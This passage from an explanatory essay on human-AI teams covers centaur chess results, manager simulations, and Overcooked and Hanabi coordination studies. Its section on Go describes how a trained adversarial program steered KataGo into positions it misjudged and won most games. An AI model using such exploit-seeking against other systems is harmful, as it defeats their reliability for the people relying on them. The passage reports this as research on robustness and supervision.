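The ICCF has looked for ways to make its events more competitive. Edwards saw some promise in a new tie-break rule proposed at its 2023 congress. The ICCF also runs events in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position of the pieces behind the pawns. (Promoters now call this variant "freestyle chess" too, but it doesn't involve using engines.) Shuffling removes most opening preparation, which Nickel had identified as the centaurs' advantage, so a high rate of wins would suggest that people were contributing something else. One such final, with only seven players, ended on 9 June 2026, nearly four years after it started. But KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reported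 that several players had lost games by running out of time, which "significantly disturbed" the results.

### What the draws conceal

Most experts believe chess is a draw with correct play, which would mean that no move from the starting position forces a win. Nelson Hernandez, a member of the Intagrand team, wrote in the TalkChess discussion that a move can preserve the current outcome efficiently, preserve it by a longer route, or lose half a point or more. Only the last kind affects the result. Once both sides almost never make such moves, their games end in draws, even if one side's other moves are much better.

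A person could therefore improve many of an engine's moves without winning a single extra game, and the results would look much the same as if the person had added nothing. Suppose a centaur plays the same engine running alone and wins 2% of the games, loses 1% and draws the rest. Its score is 50.5%, a lead of less than 4 Elo points. They would have to play about 1,150 games for that lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the 32nd championship final had only 136 games and took more than two years.

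More finals would not solve the problem, because only centaurs play in them. If the same people keep qualifying, some centaurs may be better than others, but an engine left alone for three days a move might do as well as the best of them. Neither the near absence of decisive games nor Edwards's title shows whether people still add playing strength.

### A match that could settle it

A test could reduce draws by starting from unbalanced positions. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running contest between engines, already choose risky, unbalanced openings for this reason. The centaur and its opponent would play each opening twice, swapping sides, so that neither had the better position overall. A player would win the pair by winning from the better position and drawing from the worse one. If the centaur won 20% of pairs and lost 10%, the same two-to-one ratio as before,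 about 110 pairs would be enough to detect its advantage, which would take 220 games instead of 1,150.

A fair test would give both sides the same engines, hardware and time, including the person's thinking time. If the centaur runs several engines, the engine-only side should run them too and follow a fixed rule when they disagree.

Choosing the openings is harder. Ozymandias suggested drawing them by lot from a pool too large for anyone to prepare. That would be fair, but it would rule out the kind of preparation Edwards used to beat Lobanov, and probably remove most of the advantage that Nickel observed in 2014. If the organisers announced the openings months ahead, a centaur victory might show only that people prepare well. It would be best to play the match both ways, and at both 90 minutes a game and several days a move, since Cowen and the Rybka users expected different answers at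 the two speeds. The organisers should also record every move on which the person overrode the engine, because a person helps only by saving more half points than they lose, and the final score doesn't show the two separately.

### Chess as a forecast

Dario Amodei used chess as the precedent when he said in February 2026 that software engineering was in a "centaur phase". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking an AI's moves could beat either a person or an AI alone, but that AI alone has since overtaken such teams entirely. He expected software to go the same way, and said that disruption of entry-level office jobs was happening over a "low single-digit" number of years.

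The dates he gave fit the tournaments fairly well, but he overstated the results with the word "entirely". By 2017 the centaurs' advantage had become too small to see, but engines were not measurably better without them. The pseudonymous writer gwern made an even stronger claim on the forum LessWrong, in reply to a reader who had taken the idea of human-machine teamwork from Cowen. Gwern called it irresponsible to use chess to reassure people about jobs, because the centaur was bound to become a "net liability" once engines improved enough. Gwern added that the centaur era had lasted barely a decade, and would have been shorter if researchers had not largely abandoned computer chess after Deep Blue.

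The era lasted 17 years if we count from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 to the Freestyle Battle of 2014, or nine if we start in 2005, when Hydra crushed Michael Adams. Gwern's point about research effort is a good reason to expect a shorter period in software, which attracts far more money than chess engines ever did. But two other differences between chess and software weaken that forecast. The rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning, so a chess centaur never has to decide what to aim for, as people do when they commission a program. Draws also limit how much better a chess team can get, while a program can nearly always be made faster, cheaper or more useful.

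In his own version of the forecast, Cowen imagined someone who trains to correct a computer's reading of medical scans. This person adds real value for 13 years but needs more time each year to find an improvement, until there are none left to find. Something like this happened to Edwards. In 2017 he could beat a national champion with a single prepared move, but three years later thousands of hours of work on one game brought him only a draw.

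## What does a person contribute when the engine is the stronger player?

A centaur player who can't find better moves than the engine can still do the jobs on Tyler Cowen's list: directing the search, choosing between engines when their moves differ, managing the clock and preparing openings. Someone also has to choose an engine and adjust its settings before the game.

Programs can do at least part of each of these jobs. Any engine that plays alone already manages its own clock, and nobody seems to have measured whether a person does it better. Engines also have rules for where to search. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, examines one continuation after another. At each position it follows the move a with the highest value of

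Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the continuations already examined after that move, and P(a) is the probability that AlphaZero's neural network assigned to the move before any search. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of times it has reached the position, and C grows slowly. The second term is large for promising moves that the search has hardly tried, so the search tries them without human help.

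An engine may still take a long time to examine a good move with a very low P(a), and a person's hint can shorten that time. Stockfish works differently, but it too needed a hint to find Erdogan Günes's missed win quickly. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes similar work on fortresses, positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson found that Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, handled fortresses better when it considered several candidate moves and had guidance through the stages of the position. Programmers have since automated some of this. Joseph Ellis's Crystal, a variant of Stockfish, discards fewer lines early and includes code for detecting fortresses.

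### Is working with engines a separate skill?

If the human jobs require skill, some people should be consistently better at them than others. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) looked for such a skill by following the same players through three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess, people play unaided. In centaur chess, as the paper defines it, people with engines play other people with engines. In engine chess, the engines choose every move, but people select and tune them beforehand.

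The researchers collected data from the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, including the PAL/CSS and Infinity Chess events, and identified the players behind the aliases. They kept the members of FIDE, the international chess federation, and added those players' conventional tournament games from 2000 onwards. The sample had 112 players from 39 national federations. The players' average rating was slightly above 1800, while their engines averaged 3155.

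Krakowski and colleagues' regressions estimate what makes a win or a loss more likely than a draw, allowing for the opponent's rating, colour, age, time limit and other factors. The table gives the coefficients for the player's ordinary chess rating and for "engine skill", the label used here for a similar rating they calculated from the player's earlier results in centaur or engine tournaments.

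| Predictor and outcome | Conventional (4,929 games) | Centaur (905 games) | Engine (122 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess rating: win rather than draw | +0.0048 (p < 0.001) | +0.0001 (p = 0.80) | −0.0208 (p = 0.60) |
| Chess rating: loss rather than draw | −0.0040 (p < 0.001) | −0.0009 (p = 0.04) | −0.0273 (p = 0.78) |
| Engine skill: win rather than draw | – | +0.0216 (p < 0.001) | +0.0366 (p = 0.76) |
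| Engine skill: loss rather than draw | – | −0.0084 (p = 0.15) | −0.4232 (p = 0.04) |

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds for one extra rating point. An extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning rather than drawing by about 1.6 in conventional chess and by 1.01 in centaur chess. A player one standard deviation (183 points) stronger won conventional games about 22 percentage points more often, but the only detectable benefit in centaur games was a very slightly lower chance of losing.

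Engine skill did predict centaur results. A player one standard deviation better on that scale won 7.6 percentage points more often. In engine tournaments, players with better records lost less often, which suggests that selecting and tuning an engine matter even when no human chooses the moves. But that result rests on only 122 games, and it lost statistical significance when Krakowski and colleagues added the engine's own rating, which they had for 74 of them. The engine's rating had no detectable effect in either format. The researchers think this is because strong engines are free or cheap, so nobody gets a lasting advantage from owning one.

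Krakowski and colleagues found no significant relationship between a player's chess rating and skill in centaur games (p = 0.34), and a weak negative one with skill in engine games (p = 0.06). But both regressions compare each player with themselves at other times, so they test whether a player's skill in centaur or engine games changes when their chess rating does. The centaur column of the table is better evidence on whether grandmasters make better centaurs than club players.

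The researchers could trace the backgrounds of only 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of those 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, while only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1994. One person can have both kinds of expertise, as Vasik Rajlich did.

Hardware could explain some of the apparent skill. The regressions include the engine's rating but no measure of the computer it ran on, and a player with a fast machine at one tournament probably still had it at the next. As a check, Krakowski and colleagues replaced past results with the number of different engines a player had used, and found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. That fits their explanation, but players who use many engines may also spend more on computers.

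The data do not compare centaurs with engines directly, because the centaur and engine games come from separate tournaments. Krakowski and colleagues date the first engine tournament to 2014, so they seem to have counted the engines that played alone in the PAL/CSS events as centaurs. Like the correspondence finals, their regressions show only which centaurs did well against other centaurs. The best centaurs may have added strength to their engines, or they may have interfered less than their opponents. Ciancarini and Pareschi infer from this kind of evidence that engines replaced one human skill and created a use for another, which is reasonable but doesn't settle whether the best centaurs made their engines stronger.

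### Having the better move and recognising it

Centaur players themselves often said that their success depended on knowing when to trust the engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built a simulation to isolate that judgement. The human's place went to Maia, a network trained on human games to predict what a person would play, in this case a person rated about 1900. It predicts more than half of people's moves correctly. Its partner was Leela. Neither searched ahead, so this Leela was far weaker than the engine that competes in tournaments. The team played Stockfish as follows:

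1. Maia and Leela each propose a move.
2. If they propose the same move, the team plays it.
3. If they differ, a "manager" picks one of the two. It can't play a third move.
4. If the manager has no preference, the choice is random.
5. Stockfish replies, and the process repeats until the game ends.

Each team played 1,000 games, playing each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black. In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong. Maia alone scored 40.0% and Leela alone 35.2%, so any team that scored above 40% showed synergy, meaning it did better than either partner alone.

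| Manager | Team score | Gain over Maia alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | between 35.2% and 40.0% | none |
| Stockfish, shallowest search | 47.8% | +7.8 |
| Stockfish, best result with deeper search | 50.1% | +10.2 |
| Trained network | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| Oracle (ideal manager) | 79.9% | +40.0 |

The "subject matter expert" in the experiment was a second copy of Stockfish, and no human experts took part. It scored the two proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 94% playing its own moves, but it scored only about 50% as a manager. Being limited to two moves explains part of the gap, but the oracle had the same restriction and did much better. Shoresh and Loewenstein think Stockfish did badly because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A move that is excellent with the right follow-up may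 be bad for a team that won't find it.

The trained network did better even though it chose which partner's move to play based on the position alone, without information about the proposed moves. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed and played out the game after each proposed move, with the current version of the network managing the team. They used the results to train the next version, so the network learned from how this particular team played the rest of the game.

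The oracle is an idealized manager that knows exactly how Maia, Leela and the opponent will play, which no real manager knows. At each disagreement, it plays the game out from both moves, with the stronger partner continuing for the team, and picks the move that led to the better result. A perfect manager would also consider every later choice between the partners, so the true maximum could be higher than 80%.

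A manager that knows the opponent's replies can profit from the opponent's mistakes, so the 40 points should not all be credited to Maia's human-like judgement. Such a manager would probably gain something even by choosing between Leela's first and second choices.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then made the partners unequal by pairing the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent each time so that Leela alone scored about 50%. With the smallest gap, the trained network and Stockfish still produced synergy, and Stockfish now did better than the network. With the two larger gaps, neither produced synergy. The oracle still produced substantial gains while rarely choosing Maia's move, which suggests that a few decisions mattered a great deal.

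A weaker partner can therefore have useful information that the team cannot reliably identify in time. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the engine's move is better 95 times and the weaker partner's five times, with the same amount at stake each time. A good manager might accept four of the partner's five better moves and only one in ten of its 95 worse ones. That team would still play nine or ten worse moves for four better ones, so it would do better to follow the engine every time. In the simulation, the team reached Cowen's "flip point" without Maia getting any worse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also describes this point.

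A person probably couldn't learn a simple rule for when to overrule the engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where the trained network preferred Maia with those where it preferred Leela, using 15 features that a chess player would understand, such as the number of legal moves and the safety of the pieces. No single feature differed much between the two groups. A manager that used a weighted sum of the features chose the same partner every time. A deep network using the same features reached 47%, so they contain useful information, but in a complicated combination.

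Shoresh and Loewenstein also found that the trained network paid more attention to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to others. It had apparently learned some chess, and they suggest that a centaur who knew no chess would probably fail. This is compatible with the finding that chess ratings hardly predict centaur results, because the players in that sample averaged about 1800 and knew a good deal of chess. The simulation is limited because Shoresh and Loewenstein tested no people and trained each manager for one particular team and opponent.

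### Letting a program choose

Zahavy and colleagues built a team in which a program chose among players that were also programs. They trained a version of AlphaZero containing ten players with different styles, which shared one network with an extra input specifying which player to use. They trained one player only to win. They rewarded the other nine for winning and for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. The second reward fell to zero once the two were different enough, so that players did not sacrifice too much strength to be unusual.

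The team and ordinary AlphaZero played 74 unbalanced openings with both colours, at about a tenth of a second per move, and repeated the games 500 times. The team's best player was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Picking a player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points, and picking with full hindsight would have raised it to 60.

The program picked a player for each game using each player's average score in the other 499 repetitions of that opening, and it did not switch players during the game. This resembles a freestyle team's opening preparation more than its decisions at the board, because it finds the style that works best in a given opening against a known opponent. A program can evidently do this well if it can play hundreds of practice games against that opponent. Freestyle teams could rarely play that many practice games against each other, so a person who could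 guess a rival's weaknesses from a few games might still have been useful.

Choosing a player was harder in chess puzzles, where the program had no practice results to use. Each of the ten players searched the position, and a rule then picked one of them using statistics such as how highly each rated its own best move. On a small set of puzzles that strong players had designed to fool engines, the rule did no better than the best single player in the longest searches. Yet at least one of the ten players found the solution in about 11% more of the puzzles. The rule failed to pick out these correct answers, a problem similar to that of the unequal teams of Maia and Leela. Zahavy and colleagues also tried switching between players within a single search, but this worked poorly.

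People can solve most of these puzzles even though they are much weaker players than AlphaZero, so a person can contribute here. The advantage may not last long once engineers know about it. A version of AlphaZero with less training solved 12% of the set just described and 4% of a second set, which included positions inspired by the physicist Roger Penrose. After Zahavy and colleagues let it practise from the puzzle positions, without the solutions, it solved 76% of the first set and 96% of the second. In a real game, a person would also have to notice that the position was one of the rare ones that engines misjudge.

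Cowen had expected choosing between engines to be the last job that programs would take over from humans. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, he took Zahavy's work as a sign that programs were now doing it. The matches support him on opening preparation. They are weaker evidence that a program can choose between engines that disagree during a game, because the program kept one player throughout each game and all ten players were variants of AlphaZero, which probably share more blind spots than engines of different designs.

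### The strongest engine is not always the best partner

A team can also change the engine to suit the weaker player. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested this with a version of Leela playing at roughly 3050 Elo and a Maia trained on the games of players rated 1100. They used two games in which a strong and a weak player share one side of the board. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides who plays it, and the players can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses the move.

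They built three alternatives to Leela:

- Tree uses Maia's own predictions to search ahead, so it expects the kind of moves a weak player makes.
- Expector has models of the other players and picks whatever gives the best average result over the next few moves. In the tag-team game it allows for every result of the next two coin tosses.
- Attuned is Leela with extra training on 10,000 games from teams of Leela and Maia.

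All three were much worse than Leela at ordinary chess. Each then partnered with Maia against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia.

| Engine | Against Leela in ordinary chess | Tag team, with Maia as partner | Hand and brain, with Maia as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.5% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Expector (tag-team version) | 14.0% | 66.5% | – |
| Attuned (tag-team version) | 12.5% | 55.0% | – |

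Separate versions of Expector and Attuned, made for hand and brain, also beat the Leela team, scoring about 55% to 57%. In the tag-team game, a team with a second Maia in the strong player's role scored only 7.5%, so being weaker did not help by itself.

A weaker engine could win by leaving positions in which its partner did better than the stronger engine's partner. In Expector's tag-team games, Expector gave up 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But Expector's partner gave up 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

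Much of this came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, and only some of it from helping the partner. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its partner scored 57%. An engine playing alone would have no weak teammate to trap, so the 57% is the better guide to what a compatible partner could add.

The engines also depended on a good model of their partner. With a generic Maia as its model, Expector won convincingly alongside 18 of 23 networks trained to imitate particular people, but its median score fell to 53.3%. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, the Expector designed for Maia scored only 44%. The engine had to account for the kind of mistakes its partner makes as well as the partner's strength.

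The partners were all programs, and the rules required the strong player to share the moves. A freestyle player can let the engine choose every move, in which case the two don't need to be compatible. But if the person wants to keep choosing moves, the engine's first choice may be the wrong one to play if it leads to a position that only the engine can handle.

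## What happens when people and AI share the play in other games?

In freestyle chess, a person with no better idea can always play the engine's move. In many other games, the person and the AI play side by side, each with their own character or hand of cards. Neither can overrule the other, and a person who trusts the AI completely still has to make their own moves. The result depends on how well the two can predict each other.

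Testing for synergy also takes more work in such games. "The AI alone" has to mean a team with an AI player in every seat, and "the person alone" a team of people. For two players,

synergy = P(person with AI) − max[P(two people), P(two AIs)].

A mixed team may do worse than two AIs because the person is the weaker player, even if the partners cooperate perfectly. It may also do worse because the partners misread each other's moves, which can happen even when both play well.

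Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use a small example to explain why an AI that assumes perfect play gains from an opponent's mistakes but can lose badly from a partner's. The AI chooses left or right, and then a person makes a choice that decides the score. In the competitive version, the AI goes right because that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person replies badly. In the cooperative version, the AI goes left because a good reply would earn the pair 8 points, but a bad reply earns them 1, the worst score in the game.

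### A stronger player joins the team

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied what happens when an AI takes a human teammate's place. They used Dash and Dine, a game from Super Mario Party on the Nintendo Switch, in which players have one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Bruce Kogut described the experiment in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024):

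1. Each participant played four rounds alone, which gave the researchers a measure of skill.
2. The participants formed 110 two-person teams. Two teams shared a screen and made up a "firm", so players had to work with their partner and avoid crashing into the other team.
3. They played six rounds.
4. In some teams, the game's built-in AI then replaced one of the two people for another six rounds.

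Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people outperformed it. If solo scores added up, replacing a person with the AI should have raised a team's total by about 9%. Instead, in the first round after the change, teams with an AI member collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their original members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round. Over all six rounds, teams with an AI member collected about three fewer ingredients, a loss of roughly 4%.

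Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that performance declined significantly when low- and medium-skilled teams gained an AI teammate, but not when highly skilled teams did. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that the most skilled players' teams collected slightly more after the change. He advises companies to give AI teammates to their best workers first, though a few minutes of a video game is weak evidence for that advice.

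Part of the 8% may come from losing a familiar partner, whoever the replacement is. According to an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also brought new human players into some teams, which is the right comparison for separating this effect from that of adding an AI. When the magazine asked Kogut about this, he gave no figure for those teams, but said that the arrival of an AI also hurt the all-human team on the same screen, and that this spillover was unique to AI. The losses of these all-human teams contributed as much to the firms' overall decline as those of the teams with an AI member.

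Poor coordination and lower effort could both explain these results. People bumped into other players more often once an AI had joined. They also reported less trust and motivation, and 84% preferred their human teammates even though the AI could have helped them earn a bonus. The spillover points more to poor coordination, since the neighbours still had human partners but shared the screen with a character that moved in unfamiliar ways. The recovery does too, because people can learn to anticipate a new player within a few rounds. But the experiment cannot rule out that the neighbours were also demoralised.

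Kogut's account gives no score for a team made up entirely of AI players. The average team with an AI did worse than two people did, which rules out synergy whatever two AIs would have scored. Highly skilled teams gained slightly from the AI, but two AIs might have done better still, so it is unclear whether those teams achieved synergy.

An AI that is no stronger than its human partner can also make a team worse. *The best team player* (University of Newcastle, 2023) describes a study in which people played a computer task resembling the arcade game Pong. The researchers matched the AI's skill to the human players' skill, but teams of two people still outperformed teams of a person and an AI. The university attributes this to people being better at understanding and adjusting to a partner.

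Carroll and colleagues mention that teams of people and AI have also done well in the combat game Dota and in Capture the Flag, but they suspect that the AI's individual ability accounted for the success. Weak cooperation is hard to see when a strong player can do a lot alone, so they built a test in which doing so was difficult.

### Cooking with a partner who expects a copy of itself

Their test is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a small kitchen and try to serve as many onion soups as they can before time runs out. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. In some of the five kitchens the chefs easily get in each other's way, and in one neither chef can finish a soup alone.

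Carroll and colleagues trained some agents (programs that act in the game) by "self-play", in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Others practised with a population of similar agents. A third type, called human-aware in the table at the end of this section, practised with a program that imitated people. The researchers recorded 12 to 17 pairs of people in each kitchen, then used half of the recordings to build this practice partner and the other half to build a separate imitation of a person for testing.

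The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies and much worse with the simulated person. To find out how much of this was due to the simulated person's lower skill, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with that test partner. Its score indicates roughly what a well-matched partner could achieve. The shortfall then has two parts:

two AIs − mixed team = (two AIs − well-matched team) + (well-matched team − mixed team).

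The first bracket is the loss from having a less skilled player on the team, and the second is the loss from a poor match. Both were above zero. The mismatch was large enough that self-play agents struggled to do as well as a program that only copied human play. The human-aware agents did much better but did not close the whole gap.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that self-play agents struggled with people because they relied on conventions that work for two copies of the same program but that a person can't know in advance. In one kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one, and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on both players moving in a set direction for each part of the job. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

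Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agents scored significantly higher overall than both other types. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, probably because people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, for example, people learned which route the self-play agent kept to and stood out of its way. Some of a mixed team's success may therefore come from the person learning to work around the AI.

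In some kitchens, a person with a human-aware agent outscored two people. It is harder to say whether a mixed team could beat two AIs. That happened once in the simulations, with one of the two seat assignments in a kitchen that gives the chefs different advantages. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the simulated person's role was hard for agents to learn. That would be a benefit of dividing the work, but the "person" was a program, and better training might have taught an agent the same role.

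An agent also needs an accurate model of its partner. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that calculated nearly perfect joint plans and revised them after every move. It did badly with the simulated person, largely because its plans assumed the person would move much faster than they did. The planner did well when given an exact model of the simulated person, but with a slightly wrong model it got stuck in loops and could do worse than with no human model.

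Later researchers had agents practise with a wider range of partners, which helps only if the range includes what people actually do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent that had practised with a varied pool of partners still mixed onions into the soup, which made the order worthless. Its practice partners had made the highest-scoring soup in different ways, but none had preferred a different soup.

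*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports better results for CoMeDi, an agent that practised with several deliberately different conventions. Twenty-five people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Beating an expert human partner is a demanding standard, but two copies of a strong agent might still have scored higher than CoMeDi did with people.

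### Secret conventions in Hanabi

Prediction matters even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own. They try to build five piles in ascending order, one for each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or spend a token to give a hint, such as pointing out all the partner's red cards. Players may not communicate in any other way. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

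Hints in Hanabi are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Two copies of a program can settle on almost any code. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A person would have no reason to read the hint that way, and another AI might not either. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents from separate training runs of the same method scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

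In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues collected published average scores for two-player Hanabi in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. The table shows five of the agents. The first three learned by practising, and the last two follow rules that programmers wrote.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
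| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Implicature AI | 18.9 | – | about 15 |

The three learning agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves. The second version of SAD also played well with other AI agents but scored only 9.2 with people, so learning to cooperate with unfamiliar programs did not prepare it for human partners. Other-Play's training discouraged arbitrary codes, such as using red rather than blue as a signal. Hanabi's rules treat all colours alike, so a code that depends on a particular colour will fail with a partner who has chosen another. But Other-Play relies on its partner having been trained to avoid such codes too, and some versions learned them anyway.

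Intentional AI is the exception, because it scores higher with people than with a copy of itself. It uses an explicit model of how a human player interprets hints. This still isn't synergy by the formula above, because two people do better. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. All these comparisons are rough because the studies used different players and decks. *The Hanabi Challenge* also notes that people online often abandon games once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts their averages.

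For learning agents, synergy is almost impossible to show on this measure. Two copies of Other-Play average 24.1 out of 25, so even a flawless mixed team could gain less than a point. Draws in chess similarly limit how much difference a good partner can make to the score. The mixed teams, however, scored about eight points below the AI pair, so the maximum score doesn't explain their lower scores.

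Siu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 29 people, most of whom considered themselves experienced players. Each played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based agent when paired with a copy of itself, without knowing which was which. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot, which they trusted and understood more. One participant complained that Other-Play ignored the information in the participant's hints.

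Experienced players disliked Other-Play most. Siu and colleagues point out that experience went with higher scores only in the SmartBot games, but the correlations for the two agents, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to support a difference between them. The results therefore don't establish that experienced players' knowledge of human conventions was useless with Other-Play.

How much participants liked a partner was only loosely related to how well they scored with it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. People who choose their own AI partner may therefore choose one that lowers their results.

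### Newer partners and more recent tests

Learning agents did better in a larger experiment four years later, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. Agents trained by a method called off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. In its basic form, the method produces an agent that relies on what a hint literally reveals and not on any hidden code. Each further stage produces an agent that plays as if its partner were the kind produced by the stage before.

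The fourth stage also scored highest of the eight agents when paired with a copy of itself, averaging 24.2 points, though Other-Play did better with unrelated AI agents (16.4 against 13.5). An agent can therefore play very well with itself without people disliking it as a partner. This undermines any general claim that self-trained agents are bad teammates and suggests that the earlier problem lay in the conventions they learned.

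The score people achieved with an agent was still a poor guide to how they rated it. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between score and rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43% of the card plays they flagged, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card could not go on any pile. Siu and colleagues recommend training agents to avoid moves that look irrational, even if that means giving up some good moves that a person wouldn't understand.

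Other recent work focuses on comparing partners. *CooT* (2025) introduces an agent that learns to coordinate with its partner as they play. To test it, people played Overcooked with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes a study in which 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learning agent. Because everyone played with all three, the design is good for comparing human and AI partners. However, the study was designed to validate questionnaires about teamwork, and it did not pair two AIs.

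Language models might find human conventions easier than self-play agents do, because they learn from text that people wrote. Hanabi would be a good test, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) proposes using it to see whether language models can work out what a partner knows and intends. It replaces live players with programs that imitate people, built from a large collection of human games. This makes tests cheap and repeatable, but the paper accepts that only games with real people can fully validate the imitations. Caution is warranted because Carroll and colleagues' agents got different results with simulated people than with real ones. A simulated partner that never adapts could make a language model look worse than it would with a person who adapts.

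### A blind spot in Go

In Go, as in freestyle chess, a person could check each move before the engine played it. Go also provides the best evidence that an engine far stronger than people can still make mistakes they can understand. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

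The attacking program won by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, rather than by being good at Go. KataGo then made serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go engines without further training. Expert human players could also learn the method and, without a computer's help, consistently beat engines that would easily beat them in a normal game. Wang and colleagues report that versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack still had the underlying weakness.

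These results complicate the argument that unfamiliar opponents do little harm to a self-trained program. That argument holds if the program plays perfectly, because an opponent's odd move can then only help it. KataGo does not play perfectly, and an opponent that isn't trying to play well can search for positions that KataGo misjudges. Unfamiliar behaviour can therefore hurt a program in a competitive game too, although in Go it took a deliberate search to find behaviour that did.

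The people in this research successfully attacked KataGo, but that doesn't mean a human supervisor would make it safer, because attacking the engine is easier than defending it. An attacker knows the plan and can keep steering towards the right kind of position, whereas a supervisor has to notice the danger in someone else's plan in time, find a better move and leave the engine alone in all other positions. People also learned the method from a program that had already found the weakness, so their success doesn't show that a supervisor would have discovered it.

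Whether supervision helps depends heavily on how often these dangerous positions arise. Suppose a supervisor prevents nine in ten of the losses KataGo would otherwise suffer in them, but in one in a hundred other games replaces a good move with a worse one, lowering the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If a dangerous position comes up once in 10,000 games, the supervisor saves about one game and loses about ten. If half of the opponents use the attack, the supervisor saves 4,500 games in 10,000 and loses about five. A supervisor could therefore be worthless in ordinary tournaments but very valuable against opponents who know the weakness.

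Even then, the supervisor might not have to be human. Once researchers know what the dangerous positions look like, they could try to train a program to recognise them. A second ordinary Go engine would be less reliable, since the attack also works on other engines. A fair test would pit the attacking program against KataGo alone, KataGo with a trained person and KataGo with a warning program. It should also include plenty of normal games to count false alarms.

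The table shows what the main studies compared. "AI alone" means two AI players in the cooperative games and the engine by itself in Go.

| Game and source | Conditions measured | Did the team beat the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Party (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | Person solo, AI solo, two people, person with AI | Unknown, as Kogut gives no all-AI score; the average team was at first worse than two people |
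| Pong-like task (University of Newcastle) | Two people, person with equally skilled AI | Not compared; the team was worse than two people |
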